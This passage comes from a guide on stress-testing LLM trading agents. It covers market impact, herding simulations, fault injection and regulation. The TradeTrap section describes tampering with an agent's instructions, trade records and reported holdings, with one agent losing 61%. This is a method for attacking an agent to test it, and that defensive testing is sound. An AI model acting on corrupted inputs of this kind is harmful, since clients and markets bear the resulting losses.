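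The agent's memory of famous crises could hide degradation in this design, a problem that simulated markets avoid. Simulated markets also allow a closer match than history does, because the evaluator can run one market to day 100, save the agent's portfolio and message history, and continue it twice, once with a crash and once without. Any systematic difference between the two branches must come from the crash. The main drawback is that a simulated crash may lack features that make real ones difficult, such as misleading news.

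The evaluator should then run the same crises as ordinary replays, where the agent keeps the portfolio its own decisions produced. If its decisions deteriorate both in these replays and with fixed starting portfolios, the agent has trouble judging a crisis. If they deteriorate only in the replays, it probably has trouble recovering from its earlier choices, and tighter limits on what it can hold in calm markets may be the more effective remedy.

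## Testing what a price replay cannot show

All of these replays run on recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. If an agent sells ten million dollars of a bond fund on 12 March 2020, the fund still closes at its historical price. The assumption that trades don't move prices is close to true for one small account, but it becomes less accurate as the account grows, as buyers withdraw, or as thousands of accounts run the same agent.

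### How selling moves a price

A quoted price holds only for a limited number of shares. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at 50.00 dollars and another 1,000 at each cent below that. An agent that sells 5,000 shares uses up five of these prices, so the best remaining price is 49.95, 0.1% lower. Traders call this *market impact*. Many of the waiting buyers are dealers, who cut back in a crisis because they don't want to hold falling shares. If buyers will take only 100 shares at each price, the same sale uses up 50 prices and the best remaining price is 49.50, a fall of 1%.

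For larger orders, traders often estimate impact with a square-root law. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses a version that amounts to this for a quick sale:

price fall = daily volatility × √(amount sold / amount normally traded in a day).

The table applies it to a fund that trades $100 million a day, when every account sells $10,000 worth on the same day.

| Accounts selling | Share of a day's trading | Price fall, calm (1% daily volatility) | Price fall, crisis (4% daily volatility) |
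|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 4% |

A replay shows a fall of zero in every row. For the single account, this error is smaller than PortBench's trading costs, but for 10,000 accounts in a crisis it is 40% of a conservative client's drawdown tolerance.

The first sales can also trigger more sales. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 2%, and every 1% fall prompts agents to sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. The 2% fall leads to a further 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 4%. In general, if each fall causes a further fall *κ* times as large, the total is the first fall divided by (1 − *κ*). At *κ* = 0.8 the 2% becomes 10%, and at *κ* = 1 the total has no limit. Kohli derives this formula for price impact that is proportional to sales. Under the square-root law, each extra sale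 moves the price less than the one before, so most cascades slow down by themselves.

### A simulated crash with a known best choice

To study these effects, researchers have to build a market in which prices respond. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrashGym*, built one with a single asset and a full list of buy and sell orders. Each run lasts 96 steps, and a large sale at step 8 starts the trouble. It can spread in three ways:

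- The dealer lowers its quotes permanently, by an amount that depends on how large the sale was compared with the orders waiting to buy.
- The dealer also offers to trade fewer shares as the price falls, down to a quarter of its usual amount.
- A trader who has borrowed to buy must sell part of its position whenever its own money falls below a required margin. These sales lower the price, which can force it to sell again.

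Lu and colleagues can switch the second and third mechanisms on or off separately, so the simulated markets differ in what makes a crash worse. The amount the dealer offers drops sharply at step 8 in every market, regardless of the price.

In this market, the language model acts as a policy adviser, not a trader. It chooses one of two interventions before the sale: make the indebted trader sell half its position early, or post a standing order to buy 40 units at every step. The early sale helps most if forced selling is the main danger, and the standing order helps most if buyers are likely to disappear. Before choosing, the model may run up to eight experiments in a laboratory copy of the market.

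The simulator then runs both interventions in a second copy, hidden from the model, with new random events. It scores each by how far and how long the price stays below its pre-crash level, plus trading fees. The model's *regret* is the gap between the scores of the better intervention and the one it chose, averaged over eight repeats.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on 24 new markets, with two decisions in each.

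| What the model could do before choosing | Average regret | Best choice made |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description only | 8.9 | 30 of 48 |
| Run experiments that returned uninformative results | 6.5 | 33 of 48 |
| Run experiments in a full copy of the market | 3.8 | 37 of 48 |
| Run experiments in a simpler copy | 2.7 | 44 of 48 |

Experiments in the full copy cut average regret by 57% compared with reading alone. The 95% interval for the reduction was 1.0 to 9.5 units. But the comparison with uninformative experiments was inconclusive, so part of the gain may have come from using the tools or seeing what a crash looks like. Two other models left too many decisions unfinished for a comparison. The stakes were also small, since a regret of 8.9 is equivalent to the price being 0.01% lower for four or five of the steps after the crash began.

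The scoring method is more useful to an evaluator of trading agents than these results are. A replay can calculate what a small investor would have earned by holding instead of selling, but it can't do this for a seller large enough to move the price. It also contains only one version of what happened next. A simulator can run many continuations from the same moment and compare the average result of each choice. Suppose that over 200 continuations selling everything loses 4% on average, selling half loses 5% and holding loses 7%. An agent that holds has a regret of 3 percentage points, even if prices rebounded in the continuation it experienced. This method avoids the unfairness of a hindsight reference and, unlike PortBench's lookback reference, doesn't assume that recent trends will continue.

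However, the best choice in a simulated market depends on the designers' assumptions. In CrashGym the asset's true value never changes, so every fall below it is a mispricing. An evaluator relying on that assumption would conclude that agents should buy in a crash, but LUNA holders who followed that advice would have lost a lot of money. Evaluators should vary the assumptions about recovery and check whether the agents' ranking changes.

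### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what happens when many agents trade the same stock. They first measured how three models manage a position of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market snapshots, three times each. The snapshots differed in recent price changes and in whether the position was new or already down 3%.

The models behaved very differently when only the price had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

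Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a one-hour simulated market. Other traders buy when the price is below the share's true value of $100, but each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes. An outside seller starts the crash by selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2% even without any agents.

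| Agents in the market | Deepest fall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Deepest fall, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Deepest fall, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 400, with the US exchange pause | 12.9% | – | – |
| 400, with a fast halt and hard limits | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause in the third row stops trading for five minutes when a price stays at the edge of a permitted range. It reduced the damage from the DeepSeek agents but didn't eliminate it. The agents also left their own clients 6.9% behind an investor who simply held the shares.

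A passing result in a replay would not reveal this. In PortBench's October version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed within the aggressive drawdown limit in all three crises, but a replay fills an agent's sales at prices they could not affect. The drawdown gate may even favour the most dangerous agents. Wang and Saxena tested a *stop-loss*, a rule that sells the whole position after a 3% loss. A single agent with this rule would look very safe in a replay. When every agent had it, the share lost over half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because the first agents to sell drove the price low enough to trigger the rule for others.

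If the industry adopted a common 10% drawdown limit, developers would have a reason to make their agents sell at 8% or 9%. Each agent would then be more likely to pass, but the market would become more fragile. This is a good argument against publishing a single limit that every agent must meet.

The two controls in the last row don't use the language model. The *fast halt* freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The *hard limits* cap the size of each position and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Either control alone was enough in this crash. One drawback is that the fast halt also stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times in an average calm hour, compared with 0.6 times for the DeepSeek agents.

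These figures depend on an unusually thin market. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, more than half the number the outside seller sells. When Wang and Saxena doubled the number of traders who buy below true value, the crash was 4.6% without agents and 8.6% with them. The DeepSeek agents made the crash at least 3.5 percentage points deeper in every setting tested, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

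The controls work by preventing sales, which is the right policy in a market that recovers within the hour. Wang and Saxena also tested a lasting 8% fall in the share's true value, and clients again did better if their agents stopped trading. But the value fell only once in that test. In a decline like that of 2022, an agent that stopped trading after losing 3% would keep its holdings throughout and could easily break a 10% drawdown limit.

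### Adding agents to real crises

Kohli's model works over days instead of minutes. It takes the actual returns of 20 large US companies during seven crises, adds automated advisers that manage part of the market, and lets their trades move prices. The advisers follow fixed rules instead of using language models, though Kohli bases the similarity of their market views on measurements of real language models. Half of the advisers reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve theirs after a 15% drawdown. The table shows the results when advisers manage 10% of the market.

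| Crisis | Deepest fall without agents | Change with agents, in percentage points | Change with agents and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 2020, COVID crash | 39.7% | +8.6 | +2.5 |
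| 2022, market decline | 17.8% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 858 basis points because volatility jumped and they all sold within days. In 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point, so the low was no deeper. Their selling still pushed prices down along the way, by as much as 6.0% in 2008 and 2.1% in 2022, and an investor who had to sell on one of those days would have lost more.

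A 10% share of the market would be several trillion dollars, far more than retail agents are likely to manage today. But the effect shrinks more slowly than the agents' market share. At 5% of the market, they still deepened the 2020 crash by 6.1 points, roughly what the square-root law implies. The estimates rest on three random runs per crisis, and the range for 2022 includes both a deeper and a shallower fall. All 20 companies have prices from 1990 to 2022, so the sample excludes banks that failed in 2008. The model has no bonds, so it can't show what agents would do when shares and bonds fall together.

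The two studies seem to conflict on whether using different models would help. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models, the agents deepened the crash to 12.8% instead of 17.3%. In Kohli's model, spreading clients over ten AI providers instead of a few changed the risk of collective selling by only 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is probably because Wang and Saxena's models differ in when they sell, while Kohli's providers favour different shares but use the same rules for cutting risk. Using different models therefore helps little if every agent has the same stop-loss.

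Kohli's safeguards vary the selling thresholds from client to client, spread each sale over five days, and cap the agents' total trading on days of heavy selling. Together they reduced the measure of collective selling by 63% at no detectable cost to clients. The estimated benefit was also large in the 2020 replay, but the remaining 2.5 points have a margin of error of 2.6 points.

An evaluator can do a rough version of these tests without building a market:

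1. Run the agent through a crisis for 100 invented clients with different holdings and purchase dates.
2. On each date, add up how much of each asset they sell.
3. Scale this up to all the money the agent might manage, and estimate the price fall with the square-root law.
4. Lower the recorded prices by that amount, let the agent decide again, and see whether it sells more.

For example, suppose 50,000 customers each hold 4,000 dollars of a fund that trades 600 million dollars a day. If 60% of the invented clients sell half their holding on 9 March 2020, the full customer base would sell 60 million dollars of the fund, a tenth of a normal day's trading. With daily volatility of 4%, the price would fall another 1.3%. If the adjusted prices lead most of the remaining clients to sell, the developer should change the selling rule before adding customers. This test leaves out other firms' agents,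 whose holdings the evaluator can't see.

### Faulty data, outages and delays

A replay normally gives the agent correct data and working tools. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when part of the system is faulty. Their two agents, one that chooses its own steps and one that follows a fixed sequence, traded about 100 large US shares, many of them in technology, over one October. The replay included no trading costs.

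| What was wrong | Flexible agent: return | Flexible agent: maximum drawdown | Fixed-sequence agent: return | Fixed-sequence agent: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.8% | 2.3% | about +1% | about 1.6% |
| Instructions | +0.9% | 8.1% | +0.6% | 1.8% |
| Records of past trades | +1.9% | 3.4% | −0.2% | 1.7% |
| Reported current holdings | +9.8% | 3.1% | −61.0% | 92.0% |

The fixed-sequence agent lost most of its money when the system misreported its holdings, because it kept trading on the wrong figure until its positions averaged more than six times its capital. A program that compared total positions with the broker's records could have stopped it early. The same type of fault raised the flexible agent's return by making it put more money into fewer shares in a rising market.

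Only one of these six faulty runs would fail a 10% drawdown gate, so a good return or a small drawdown in a calm month is poor evidence that an agent's system works. The tables give a single figure for each condition, and other agents' returns have varied by several percentage points between identical runs. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but the 61% loss is far too large to be.

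Yan and colleagues studied deliberate interference, but ordinary failures can leave an agent with the same wrong information. An evaluator can introduce such failures during the worst week of a replay:

| Failure | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Prices stop updating | Check the time of the last price and refuse to trade on an old one |
| The language model doesn't respond | Keep enforcing the limits and alert a person |
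| The broker completes only half an order | Read the actual holdings before placing another order |
| A confirmation arrives late | Check whether the order went through before sending it again |

The results to report are the extra loss compared with a normal run on the same dates and any breach of the client's limits. Both the test run and the normal run need to be repeated several times.

Delays need a separate test. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, and found that its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision. This hardly matters to an agent that trades weekly, but an agent that trades during the day could be acting on an outdated price. The evaluator can delay every order by one minute, then ten minutes, then an hour in separate runs, to find how long a delay makes the agent break its limits.

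Making the model faster may help one client but hurt the group. In LiveTradeBench's delay test, slower action reduced individual agents' returns. In Wang and Saxena's market, though, DeepSeek agents that decided every minute instead of every four deepened the crash to 35.9%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the simple rule that stops trading is the part of the system that needs to be fast. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

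### What regulators require

Professional firms already have to meet some of these standards. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, require an investment firm to test an algorithm before using or substantially updating it, to check that it behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly markets, and keeps working under stress. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades of the past six months. It must limit the size and price of orders before they reach the market and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The UK kept nearly identical rules when it left the EU.

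The main US rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes, and review these controls at least once a year. The rule doesn't require anyone to test the strategy that produced the orders.

| Test | EU RTS 6 and UK version | US Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in stressed markets | Required, but the firm chooses the method | Not required |
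| Maximum drawdown in a past crisis | No set limit | Not required |
| Quality of investment decisions | No set standard | Not required |
| Limits on orders | Required | Required |
| Switching the algorithm off | Required | No separate requirement |
| Many firms' agents selling together | No joint test | Not required |

Guidance on *model risk*, the danger of relying on a faulty model, comes closer to testing decisions. The US Federal Reserve told banks in its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, to have independent staff challenge a model, monitor it in use and compare its output with actual outcomes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority introduced similar principles for large banks in 2024. A bank could use a decision-quality threshold as part of such a review, but neither document specifies one. Both were written for banks, so they don't apply to a retail investor who connects an agent to a brokerage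 account.

Bank of England officials became more concerned about AI during 2026. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, had already asked whether AI could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 Hall, a member of the committee that watches for risks to the financial system, told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, where agents all trade in the same direction.

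The fullest statement came in June in *Agents of change*, by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that agents reacting alike could amplify volatility in a crisis. She said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person probably could not approve every action. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch. Reuters described this as a potential shift for the Bank, which had for years considered existing rules sufficient (Seers, 2026).

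In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

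The officials were warning about what could happen, and none pointed to a crash that AI agents had caused. Better evidence may come from a simulation that the Bank is building with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. It will compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make them act alike. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced the work in June, before it had any results.

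### Safeguards for live trading

No test can cover every crisis, so some protection should work even if the test result is wrong. The simplest is to limit the amount at stake. If a client has 100,000 dollars and can afford to lose 10%, the agent should manage no more than 10,000, so that the client can bear losing all of it. This works only if the agent is barred from borrowing, short selling and any other trade that can lose more than its cost. A few good months don't justify raising the amount, because they are not evidence of how the agent would behave in a crisis.

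In *shadow trading*, which comes before trading with real money, the agent receives live data and makes decisions, but the system records its orders instead of sending them. Using live data avoids contamination, and the trial can reveal practical faults, such as missing data or instructions that the broker's software would reject. It can't show whether the orders would have gone through at the expected price. Running a small real account alongside the shadow one can measure the difference between expected and actual prices. If real trades cost 0.4% and the replay assumed 0.15%, the evaluator should rerun the crisis tests with the higher figure, and probably with a much higher one for the worst days.

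Hard limits should be enforced by a separate program that uses the broker's figures and can't be changed by the language model. At a minimum, they should cover the size of each order, the share of the portfolio in any one asset, total exposure and the loss at which trading stops. An evaluator should test this program too, by giving it orders that break each limit and checking that it rejects them all.

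The right response to reaching the loss limit depends on how many accounts use the agent. One small account can sell immediately without affecting the market, which may best protect a client who can't afford further losses. If thousands of accounts would sell at once, it is safer to stop new trades, alert a person and reduce holdings in stages, with different thresholds for different clients. In Kohli's simulations, spreading sales over five days reduced collective selling by 24%, but five days is a long time in a crash like the one in March 2020. Because a plan to sell in time may fail, a client who needs a firm loss limit should hold fewer risky assets from the start.

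Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. A provider may update or withdraw a model, and a developer may change the prompt, the data source or the tools. The evaluator can save about 60 past decisions, half from calm periods and half from crises, and have every new version make them again. Suppose two runs of the old version differ, on average, in where they put 4% of the portfolio. If the new version differs from the old one by 5%, the change may be ordinary variation, though the evaluator should still check the crisis decisions separately. If it differs by 12%, the agent needs the full set of crisis tests again, starting with the reduced stake. The evaluator should also check that the most recent crisis in the test still falls after the new model's training cutoff.
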